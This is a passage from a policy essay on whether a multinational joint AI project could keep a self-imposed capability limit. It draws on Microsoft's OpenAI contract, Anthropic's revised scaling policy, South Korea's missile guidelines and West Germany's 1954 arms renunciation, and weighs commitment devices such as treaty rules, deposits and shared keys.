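Suppose each member of a ten-member project thinks that each of its nine partners has an independent 5% chance of cheating. The chance that at least one partner is cheating is then 37% (1 − 0.95⁹). If members start their own programmes as a precaution only when that chance exceeds 50%, nobody does so yet. Then one government buys a large cluster for its hospitals and keeps inspectors out. If the other members raise their estimate for that government to 40%, the chance that at least one partner is cheating rises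 to 60% (1 − 0.95⁸ × 0.6), and they start their own programmes.

When the next government takes precautions, even just buying chips and keeping its best researchers at home, the others see what looks like more cheating. If two partners are each thought 40% likely to be cheating, the estimated chance that at least one member of the group is cheating rises to 75%. This can happen even if all ten governments preferred to keep the limit and none had broken it when the first doubt arose.

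The numbers are invented, and real suspicions would not be independent. But larger coalitions are more exposed to this problem, because each new member is another government that the others might suspect. The first government could easily stop the process by letting inspectors into its cluster, but only if it did so before the others spent money on precautions.

### Microsoft: second place by contract

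Microsoft is the closest example of a developer that said it wanted to stay a few months behind the frontier, but it was also under a limit it had not chosen freely. Its agreement with OpenAI barred it from pursuing its own AGI research or training a model above a set amount of computation, according to *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). The Decoder reports that the bar on independent AGI research would have lasted until 2030.

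In April 2025, while those terms were in force, Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman said his strategy was to "play a very tight second", with models three or six months behind the frontier (NBC San Diego, *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models*). He said waiting made it cheaper to build a model for a specific use, and that repeating other developers' work was unnecessary. But he also called it "mission-critical" for Microsoft to become self-sufficient in AI in the long term.

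By August, Suleyman's emphasis had changed. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models* that Microsoft had released a text model trained on about 15,000 H100 chips, and that Suleyman said the company needed the expertise to create the strongest models in the world. The contract still barred Microsoft from working on AGI.

The two companies signed a new agreement in October 2025 that allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with others. Compute thresholds would still apply if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared that AGI existed (Microsoft, 2025). Those thresholds were well above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time, so they would not have held Microsoft back immediately. Microsoft's announcement of further changes to the agreement in April 2026 does not mention the thresholds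 (Microsoft, 2026).

| Date | Terms of the limit | Suleyman's stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | No independent AGI work, and a compute cap | Three to six months behind |
| August 2025 | Unchanged | In-house ability to build the strongest models |
| November 2025 | Free to pursue AGI, with high thresholds for work that uses OpenAI's technology | The "absolute frontier", after several years |
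| April 2026 | Free to pursue AGI | "Just behind the frontier" is an "enormous advantage" |
| June 2026 | Free to pursue AGI | Training its own models "at the absolute frontier" |

Suleyman's April 2025 statement is weak evidence that Microsoft chose restraint, because the company could not lawfully have done much else. His praise for second place a year later is better evidence, since the legal restriction had ended by then. Albergotti (2026), who reported that remark in *Microsoft doesn't mind following the leader on AI*, heard "a generous serving of cope" in it. Microsoft still could not lead. In November 2025, Suleyman had told Axios that his new team would need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models (*Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*).

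*Microsoft AI CEO* (Jungco, 2026) reports the June statement, in which Suleyman again gave self-sufficiency as the reason. The Decoder's *Microsoft restructures AI division to chase superintelligence* describes the risk behind that goal. Microsoft could lose control of an important part of its products because companies such as Anthropic want their models to run the work inside other companies' software. Semafor also reported in June that Microsoft's shares had fallen 16% since January, partly because investors worried that competitors were taking its business.

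Microsoft had stayed behind the frontier in unusually comfortable conditions. Suleyman told Albergotti that Microsoft could use preview versions of the best models, both in its products and to develop its own models. Its licence to OpenAI's models also runs to 2032. Even so, Microsoft decided that it needed to be able to lead. A coalition of middle powers would have no such licence, so its members would probably become uneasy about staying behind sooner.

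The two companies lifted the limit as part of a commercial bargain. Microsoft supported OpenAI's restructuring and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. If the US government held a veto over a joint project's limit, it could trade that veto away in the same way, perhaps for something unrelated to AI safety.

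Microsoft and OpenAI also had trouble with a threshold they could not define. According to reporting quoted by Willison, their 2023 agreement treated AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. In October 2025 they handed the question to an independent panel of experts. Six months later, they agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would run until 2030 whatever its technology achieved, so the payments no longer depended on a definition of AGI. Members who wrote "AGI" into a capability ceiling could expect similar arguments.

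In November 2026 Microsoft said its mission was to build "the very best models in the world", but it still sells models that trail the leaders. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) advertises a coding model with 98% of the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price. Microsoft is no longer willing to say that it will stay behind the leaders in every product, though it may well do so in some for years.

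### Anthropic: a promise with no outside holder

Anthropic set its own limits, and no other party had to agree when it changed them. In March 2023 it wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and did not release it publicly until the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. But it also argued that safety research needed access to highly capable models, and it never promised to stay behind the frontier.

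Anyone who took those statements as a rule to stay behind the frontier would soon have been disappointed. A year later, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said it beat GPT-4 on common tests. By the summer of 2026, its Fable 5 model led Epoch's index.

The company made a more formal promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's scaling outran its ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures. The limit would rise when the safeguards were ready.

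Anthropic kept to the policy when the next step was manageable. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards aimed mainly at people with modest resources who might seek chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says the company could do this alone and at reasonable cost. The next levels would have been much harder to meet. Anthropic (2026) cites a RAND report that says the highest standard of protection for model weights is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from national security agencies.

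On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the pledge to pause. It gave three reasons:

- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models were available.
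- Governments had moved slowly and were putting competitiveness and growth first. Anthropic had hoped that they would help with safeguards that no company could achieve alone.
- It expected the requirements at higher levels to be very hard to meet without collective action.

It could have kept the pledge by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it said this would have undermined the policy's spirit.

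A worry about competitors lay behind these reasons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

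Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but changed the policy because it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for. The ten governments in the earlier example likewise act on an estimate of what their partners might do. Anthropic also made the change before it reached the levels at which the pledge would have been most burdensome. A joint project might drop its limit just as early, while inspectors were still reporting full compliance.

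Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member defended the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi answers that the company is basically giving up on hard commitments and that it had already changed some requirements "when inconvenient". Both views are partly right. Anthropic now has to publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months, and in some circumstances outside experts must review them, but it decides for itself whether a model's benefits justify its risks.

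Anthropic also said it would follow stricter commitments when it could be confident that other relevant developers were doing the same. That suggests it still valued restraint but was unwilling to be restrained alone. But ten governments could not rewrite a treaty as quickly as Anthropic revised its policy, which nobody outside the company had to approve. Its chief executive and board approved version 3.0 unanimously, and Anthropic lists three more versions by 26 May, about thirteen weeks later.

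### South Korea's missile guidelines

South Korea, a middle power, has the longest of the three records. It tested its first ballistic missile in 1978. The United States feared an arms race on the peninsula and asked for limits, and in 1979 South Korea agreed to restrict the range and payload of its missiles in return for American technology.

| Date | Change to the limit | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
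| 1979 | Range of 180 km with a payload of 500 kg | South Korea wanted American missile technology |
| January 2001 | Range raised to 300 km | North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998 |
| October 2012 | Range raised to 800 km, with heavier payloads allowed at shorter ranges | North Korea had attacked a South Korean island in 2010 and kept testing rockets |
| November 2017 | Payload limit removed | North Korea had tested intercontinental missiles and a sixth nuclear device that year |
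| July 2020 | Limits on solid fuel for space rockets removed | South Korea wanted to launch its own satellites |
| May 2021 | Guidelines ended | Presidents Moon Jae-in and Joe Biden met in Washington |

South Korea's first missile limit lasted about 21 years, the next nearly 12, and the one after that about 5. The last two changes came within a year of each other. The changes concerned different things, so the intervals do not measure a single rate at which the limits weakened, but each concession made the next one easier to ask for. Once South Korea could build missiles that reached all of North Korea, the remaining restrictions protected very little.

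The defence ministry's argument was hard to answer, because North Korea had accepted no such limit and kept extending its range. A joint project under a fixed ceiling would face the same argument every time a Chinese or American developer released a better model. A follower rule would weaken the argument, because the permitted capability would rise without a new negotiation.

South Korea also worked on weapons that the rule did not cover. From 2001 the guidelines allowed cruise missiles of any range if their payload was under 500 kg, and South Korea developed one that could reportedly fly about 1,500 km. A project under a compute cap could similarly turn to distillation or to longer running times.

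The missile guidelines still lasted 42 years, and South Korea generally sought American consent before going beyond them. It depended on the United States for technology and for protection against invasion, and American troops were stationed on its territory throughout. Breaking the limit could have put that wider support at risk. The guidelines ended when the United States, which had asked for them, no longer wanted them.

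### How far the cases carry over

In all three cases, the party under the limit changed the terms openly. Microsoft renegotiated, Anthropic rewrote its policy, and South Korea asked permission. If members of a joint project did the same, outsiders would need to monitor its amendment procedure at least as closely as its chips.

All three also worried about dependence or competition. Microsoft did not want other companies to control its products, Anthropic did not want less careful developers to set the pace, and South Korea did not want its neighbour to outrange it. None said the danger its limit addressed had gone away, although Anthropic had become less sure how to measure it.

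These cases, however, are weak evidence about a joint AI project. Two concern companies, which answer to investors and can change policy with a board vote. Microsoft's contract seems to have protected OpenAI's business more than the public. South Korea is a single state with a hostile, nuclear-armed neighbour, and missile range is far easier to measure than AI capability. None of the three needed ten governments to agree before changing its limit, and none had partners that might secretly go ahead alone. A joint project might therefore keep its limit formally in place for longer while individual members stopped following it.

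All three cases also ended in a looser limit, so they can't be used to estimate how often limits survive. West Germany's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, for example, survived.

### What pulls the other way

Cost may be the strongest reason to keep the limit. A treasury that wanted a more valuable laboratory would have to pay for it, and Leicht's frontier project would cost far more than the European plan. Once the members had built a smaller project, they could not exceed the limit by much without a new round of funding, which each parliament could refuse.

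Some voters would prefer that the project not advance. Leicht expects AI to become more unpopular as people lose jobs and criminals misuse it, and he doubts that every country will be happy to pay for frontier parity "if the frontier itself is what is scaring their electorate". He treats this unpopularity as a threat to his plan, but it would help a government that wanted to defend a limit. Which way voters pushed would depend largely on whether the most recent scare was a disaster caused by advanced AI or the loss of access to it.

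Leaders of the AI companies have also made restraint easier to defend. Early in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor. In September, Amodei called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and Altman agreed. If the companies slowed down together, a joint project under a capability limit would fall behind more slowly, and its members would have less reason to raise the limit. So far these are mostly statements of intent, and the people making them still run companies that compete to release the best model.

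American control over chips might also discourage members from dropping the limit. Leicht thinks Washington could allow chip sales to a middle-power project while it did not take the project seriously, but stop them once the project began to succeed. A coalition that announced it was dropping its limit would invite such a cutoff before it had the extra chips it needed. As a remedy, Leicht proposes that members threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and memory chips from the United States. He calls this "a highly risky bet", and governments that had joined a limited project to avoid a confrontation might not want to make it.

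## What could bind the members

Most of the pressure to drop the limit will come after the members have signed, so the promise has to hold even when some of them regret it. They will keep it if they can't break it, if breaking it would hurt them more than it helps them, or if they don't want to break it.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can strengthen its position by giving up options, as long as the other side can see that they are gone. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why good intentions are not enough. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain and says it will not build dams there. People build houses there anyway because they expect it to protect the houses once they are built.

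Suppose a member of a joint AI project gains 10 if the leading developers trust the project's limit and take longer over safety tests, and loses 4 by obeying the limit. It would sign, because it would come out 6 ahead. But once the leaders have slowed down, the member already has its 10, and it could avoid the loss of 4 by lifting the limit. The leaders can foresee this, so they don't slow down, and the member gets nothing. If lifting the limit carried a penalty of 5, the member would end up with 6 by keeping its promise and 5 by breaking it. The leaders could then trust it, so the penalty would make the member better off without ever being imposed.

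The penalty for breaking the promise has to stay larger than the gain from breaking it. In the earlier example of a project that could catch up with the frontier in five years, the members gave up at most 14 index points under a twelve-month lag, but already 17 in the third year under a ceiling. If each point were worth €1 billion a year to the members, a penalty of €15 billion a year would be enough to protect the lag rule for all five years, but too small to protect the ceiling by the third year.

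### Who could undo each device

The members could bind themselves in several ways, some of which Leicht and Forethought describe for other purposes. The speeds in the table are rough estimates for a project with ten members.

| Device | Who could undo it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the founding treaty | All members together, or enough of them for a supermajority | Months, or longer if parliaments must ratify |
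| Too few chips to exceed the limit | The members, by renting more | Weeks to months |
| Chips or cloud access that depend on compliance | The supplier or its government | Immediately |
| Money that no member can withdraw | Whoever the deposit agreement names | Depends on the agreement |
| Model weights under a shared key | Enough key holders acting together | About a day |
| Independent board that can stop training | Governments, by replacing its members | About three years with staggered terms |
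| Outside guarantor with a veto | The guarantor, by consenting | One meeting |
| Limit that lapses if the leaders refuse limits of their own | The leaders, by refusing | On the expiry date |

### The treaty and its exits

How firmly a treaty limit binds members depends on how hard the treaty is to amend. Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), an amendment takes effect 30 days after every member state has accepted it in writing. Amendments to Forethought's proposed treaty would need only two-thirds of the votes.

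Whether lifting the limit takes seven of ten votes or all ten matters most after a shock. Suppose that in a quiet year each of the ten governments has an independent 20% chance of wanting to lift the limit. The chance that seven or more agree is then less than 0.1%, so the limit would very likely hold under either rule. If the United States withdrew all its models and each government's chance rose to 80%, seven or more would agree 88% of the time, but all ten would agree only 11% of the time.

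A government that loses such a vote may leave. CERN's convention barred withdrawal for its first seven years in force. A member can now leave at the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice, which gives the others one to two years of warning. A state that left an AI project on those terms would be free of the limit and would keep the researchers it had trained there. Expulsion, which CERN's members can impose by a two-thirds vote, would have the same effect, so it would be a poor punishment for a state that wanted to exceed the limit. The treaty should therefore bind members to the limit for some years after they leave.

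Even a treaty that no member could leave would protect the members only from each other. All ten could still agree to abandon their promise, just as CERN's members may agree to dissolve their organisation at any time. The United States and China would worry about that at least as much as about a single member defecting.

### Keeping the project short of chips

Members could buy too few chips to exceed the limit quickly. They would then also have too few to serve all their users, but they could rent the rest. Leicht reports that Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month for its Colossus cluster. Renting at that price would take roughly the whole monthly budget of the European project that Petropoulos and colleagues propose, so parliaments would have to vote for extra money, and outsiders would probably notice. Building a cluster takes longer than renting one, though large projects don't always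 take as long as people expect. Germany, for example, built terminals for liquefied gas within ten months of the 2022 gas shock.

A supplier could also make its sales depend on compliance. A cloud company could cut off the project's rented chips within minutes, but chips the project owned would keep working until they became obsolete. For those, the supplier could only threaten to refuse the next delivery. Forethought's draft treaty partly does this by making the right to buy frontier chips a benefit of membership.

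The supplier may not want to enforce the limit. Leicht expects Nvidia to lobby Washington to keep selling to a middle-power project, because it likes having many buyers, and a project that broke its limit would buy more chips. The US government might be stricter, but it might also stop deliveries over a trade dispute while the project was obeying every rule. Making the promise credible this way would therefore leave the members with the same dependence that the project was supposed to reduce.

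### Locked-in money and shared keys

Leicht wants the members of his frontier project to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in a way that a defector can't reverse. Each member would also own a share of the laboratory and lose its investment if it tried to cash out too early.

Making members forfeit their stake if they leave would discourage them from starting their own programmes, but it wouldn't stop them from lifting the project's limit together. The locked-in money would then pay for larger training runs, and a government that objected would have to finance something it opposed or lose its stake by leaving.

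To support restraint, the penalty has to apply to breaking the limit rather than to leaving the project. The members could deposit, say, €10 billion with a trustee outside their control, who would return it in stages as long as inspectors reported compliance. If the members raised the limit without following the agreed procedure, those that had voted to do so would lose their deposits and the others would get theirs back. With ten members contributing equally, each would have €1 billion at stake and a financial reason to vote no. A government that badly wanted a better model might still accept the loss, so the deposit would have to grow with the capability the members were giving up.

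Forethought proposes protecting model weights, "if technically feasible", with a split key like the one described earlier for locking a model that has passed its ceiling. Two-thirds of the founding members would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

If any six of a project's nine founders could unlock a forbidden model, their leaders could agree to do so by telephone within a day. The lock also would not stop them from training another such model. Outsiders would have more reason to trust the lock if opening it required a part of the key held by someone outside the coalition.

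### A board, a guarantor and an expiry date

Governments often deal with promises they may later want to break by giving the decision to somebody else, as when they let an independent central bank set interest rates. The boards in the European plan would have mostly advisory powers. To bind the members, a board would need the power to stop a training run against their wishes. It could do this with chips that stop working unless the board renews their authorisation every week.

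Such a board's independence depends on how secure its members' jobs are. CERN's convention forbids the director-general and staff to take instructions from any government, but the member states can dismiss the director-general by a two-thirds vote. If an AI project had a ten-person board, with two members appointed each year for five-year terms and dismissible only for misconduct, governments would need three years to replace a majority. They could still amend the treaty to abolish the board, or the host country could send police into the data centre.

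The members could give an outside guarantor a veto over changes to the limit. A guarantor may give up its veto when its own interests change, as the cases of South Korea and Microsoft showed. Two rival guarantors would be harder to win over at once, but American allies would be very unlikely to give Beijing a veto over their AI. A neutral state such as Switzerland would be more acceptable, but it would have little reason of its own to refuse if ten friendly governments wanted to change the limit.

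A guarantor would have more influence if it also supplied something the members valued. The United States, for example, might promise them access to its best models for as long as the project kept its limit. But the members would doubt that promise after the Fable 5 suspension, and Leicht argues that no economic incentive reliably binds the present US administration. The commitment problem would remain, because the limit would now depend on Washington keeping its promise.

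Finally, the members could accept a limit for a short period, such as three years, and renew it only if the leading developers had accepted verifiable limits of their own. A future government could then let a bad limit expire instead of having to break a promise. Forethought's draft treaty is also temporary and would expire in 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever comes sooner.

An expiry date might also give the leaders a reason to limit themselves, but only if they feared the project's full effort, and few would fear a project that was a year behind. Worse, it would free the project from its promise when the leaders had refused all restraint, which is when another contender could do the most harm.

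### West Germany's promise of 1954

In 1954 NATO needed German soldiers, but France feared a rearmed Germany, and the French parliament had just let a plan for a common European army fail. Seven states, including France, Britain and West Germany, then founded the Western European Union, a defence alliance that also limited its members' arms. West Germany promised not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. In *From Versailles to Baghdad*, a collection from the UN's disarmament research institute, Dankward Gerhold describes such restrictions as the country's "entrance fee to NATO".

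The treaty set two limits on West Germany, with different rules for amending them (German History in Documents and Images, *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty*, 1954). It had no procedure for relaxing the ban on atomic, biological and chemical weapons, though the alliance's council could update the definitions. West Germany also gave up guided missiles, larger warships and strategic bombers, but the council could change that list by a two-thirds vote if West Germany asked and NATO's supreme commander recommended it.

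An Armaments Control Agency in Paris checked both limits. A news report of October 1954 in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, promised snap checks of arms factories and depots. The routine that Gerhold describes was gentler:

1. Early each year, the agency sent every member a questionnaire about its weapons, production, imports and budget.
2. It compared the answers with NATO's data, and also with newspapers, trade journals and advertisements.
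3. It chose sites to inspect and normally gave the government at least five working days' notice.
4. A team of about three inspectors compared the site's records with the government's answers and then counted the weapons, though it usually checked ammunition only by sample.

The agency made 22 inspections in West Germany in 1962, including three at missile depots and three at missile units, according to Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament. Between 1968 and 1973 it averaged about 70 a year across all seven countries. Inspectors found private factories harder to judge than depots because production changed with prices and orders, and their assessments became accurate only after they had visited the same plant for several years.

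The Western European Union's arms control agency was weakest at overseeing nuclear weapons, the most dangerous arms. In 1962 a minister confirmed that it had no experts in nuclear weapons (Hansard's *Western European Union Armaments Control*). Six years later, another said it did not check atomic weapons at all, although Euratom, the European nuclear agency, had safeguards on West Germany's nuclear activities (Hansard (1968)). A 1957 convention would have given inspectors firmer rights in private factories, but it never took effect because France did not ratify it.

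The other members also exempted themselves where they could. CVCE's *Armaments control* reports that Britain kept its own territory outside the agency's reach and argued that its depots on the continent belonged to NATO, while France refused to let anyone inspect its nuclear facilities. According to the same account, West Germany had promised only not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, which left it free to work on them in a neighbouring country. In November 1957 it signed a secret agreement with France and Italy on military cooperation, including in the atomic field, and told the alliance only afterwards. A rule that covered only models trained at a joint AI project's own sites would similarly leave members free to train them elsewhere.

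### How the conventional limits disappeared

West Germany had made three requests to amend the list by December 1959, and one of the resulting changes exempted guided anti-tank missiles (Hansard (1959)). Gerhold counts eleven changes, six of which concerned only the navy. In one of the eleven, the council tightened the rules in 1968 by explicitly banning nuclear propulsion for German warships, just as West Germany was about to launch a nuclear-powered merchant ship.

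The approval of NATO's supreme commander was a weak safeguard, because he wanted a stronger German contribution. Naval officers who thought the limits on the fleet's size were too low drafted a letter describing a larger mission for it and left it on a desk at his headquarters, as if by accident. About a month later the letter came back with his signature, and the council raised the limits after difficult negotiations. If an AI project's guarantor relied on the project for technical advice, the project's staff could similarly draft the guarantor's case for loosening the limits.

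By the 1970s the pressure to lift the restrictions was commercial, because German shipyards were losing export orders for warships larger than the rules allowed. West Germany knew that an economic argument would not win a two-thirds majority, so it argued instead that the change would make cooperation within NATO cheaper. The council lifted the naval restrictions in July 1980, and the last conventional restrictions ended in June 1984, 29 years after the treaty took effect. According to Gerhold, the agency itself had delayed this because its staff would have had little left to do. A permanent inspectorate whose jobs depended on the limit might likewise give a limited AI project some protection.

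When ministers agreed in 1984 to phase out the remaining controls on conventional weapons, they kept the controls on atomic, biological and chemical weapons. In the 1990 treaty that preceded German unification, both German governments reaffirmed that they renounced making, possessing and controlling such weapons, and declared that the united country would do the same (FCDO (1991)). This was broader than the 1954 promise, which had not covered buying or owning them. According to a 2026 report quoted by Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, some German commentators have questioned whether the 1990 provision should remain in force.

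### Why one promise held

The amendment rules explain part of the difference, since the treaty made one limit easy to relax and provided no way to relax the other. But Konrad Adenauer, the chancellor who gave the promise, understood it to hold only while circumstances stayed broadly the same, and no later government used that reading to escape it. Three other factors probably mattered more than the amendment rules.

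West Germany was protected by the treaty, which obliged every member to give all the military help in its power if another was attacked in Europe, and NATO backed that commitment. It also had little desire for the weapons. The public had begun to debate what even small nuclear weapons would do to a country that expected to be the battlefield, and industry was busy with reconstruction. In return for its promise, West Germany had gained membership of the alliance and near-complete sovereignty, which it valued more than the weapons. Gerhold thinks the inspections worked because West Germany wanted to show that it was complying, and CVCE credits the agency with restoring trust between France and Germany.

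The conventional limits lacked some of these supports. The armed forces wanted the ships, the shipyards wanted the orders, and the allies gained from a stronger German contribution, so by the end almost nobody had a reason to defend the limits.

### CERN's ban on military work

CERN's founding convention bars the laboratory from work for military requirements and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. Both restrictions are in the article that sets out the laboratory's purposes, and both remain in the text as amended in 1971. Removing them would require amending the convention, which any single member can block. Approving a new accelerator takes only a two-thirds vote, so the members can expand the laboratory without renegotiating its purposes.

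CERN's ban on military work placed little constraint on its members because it applied only to the laboratory. France and Britain could develop nuclear weapons at home while they paid for particle physics in Geneva. The convention also lets any member withhold information that it considers important to its security. CERN's duty to publish its results helps to expose violations, because a secret programme would use staff and equipment without producing papers, and physicists from many countries could notice.

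### What an AI project would have to replace

A joint AI project could copy most of CERN's legal structure, but CERN's ban on military work would be harder for it to keep. High-energy physics has few direct military uses, whereas a better general model would help the members' armies as well as their hospitals and tax offices. A duty to publish everything would also spread the project's capabilities to developers that had made no promise to limit their own. The project could publish its test results, records of its compute use and safety incidents, but it would have to keep some weights and methods secret, so outsiders would learn less about it than they do about a physics laboratory.

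An AI project is hard to inspect, which makes it more like the hard part of the West German case than the easy part. An inspector can count tanks, but how capable a model appears in tests depends on how well the testers draw out its abilities.

The largest gap in these projects is protection for their members. West Germany could do without nuclear weapons because its allies promised to defend it with theirs. The members have no equivalent for AI, which would be a reliable right to use frontier models, at least for defence against cyberattacks. If the United States offered that right in exchange for accepting the limit, and kept its word for some years, the members would be much less tempted to exceed the limit.

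The members would all accept the same limit, which gives them an advantage that West Germany lacked. Only West Germany was subject to the production bans, and by the 1970s its politicians saw them as discrimination. No member of a joint project could complain that its partners had singled it out, though all might resent the American and Chinese developers that had accepted no limit.

### Fixed rules and changeable ones

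Making the limit impossible to relax, like the part of the 1954 treaty that lasted, would suit AI less well than chemical weapons. An AI threshold can lose its meaning in two years, whereas a chemical weapon is still recognisable after 70. A fixed compute cap would allow increasingly dangerous models as algorithms improved. A fixed capability ceiling might leave the project too weak to find software flaws that everybody else's models could exploit, and the tests for that ceiling might miss a danger unforeseen when the members signed.

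A unanimity rule also makes it hard to fix known faults in the limit. If each of ten governments independently had an 80% chance of supporting an urgent correction, all ten would agree only 11% of the time. If seven votes were enough, the correction would usually pass, but so would a decision to abandon the limit after the next cut-off.

The 1954 treaty fixed the ban but let the council update the definitions, and an AI treaty could adopt a similar compromise. It could require unanimity to permit, for example, models that can break into well-defended systems without human help, but let a smaller majority revise the tests for that skill. Disputes would then shift to the definitions. The Western European Union's members had to settle with the agency whether a training aircraft that could also fly combat missions counted towards their totals, and AI developers would have many more borderline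 cases to argue about.

A compulsory wait before any loosening of the limit would also help, because the leaders do not need a permanent promise if they can count on enough warning. If the project needed two months to rent chips and one to train a model, a year's wait would extend their warning from three months to fifteen. But members will not always agree on whether a change loosens the limit. For example, replacing a compute cap with a test of dangerous skills might make the limit stricter on hacking but looser on everything else.
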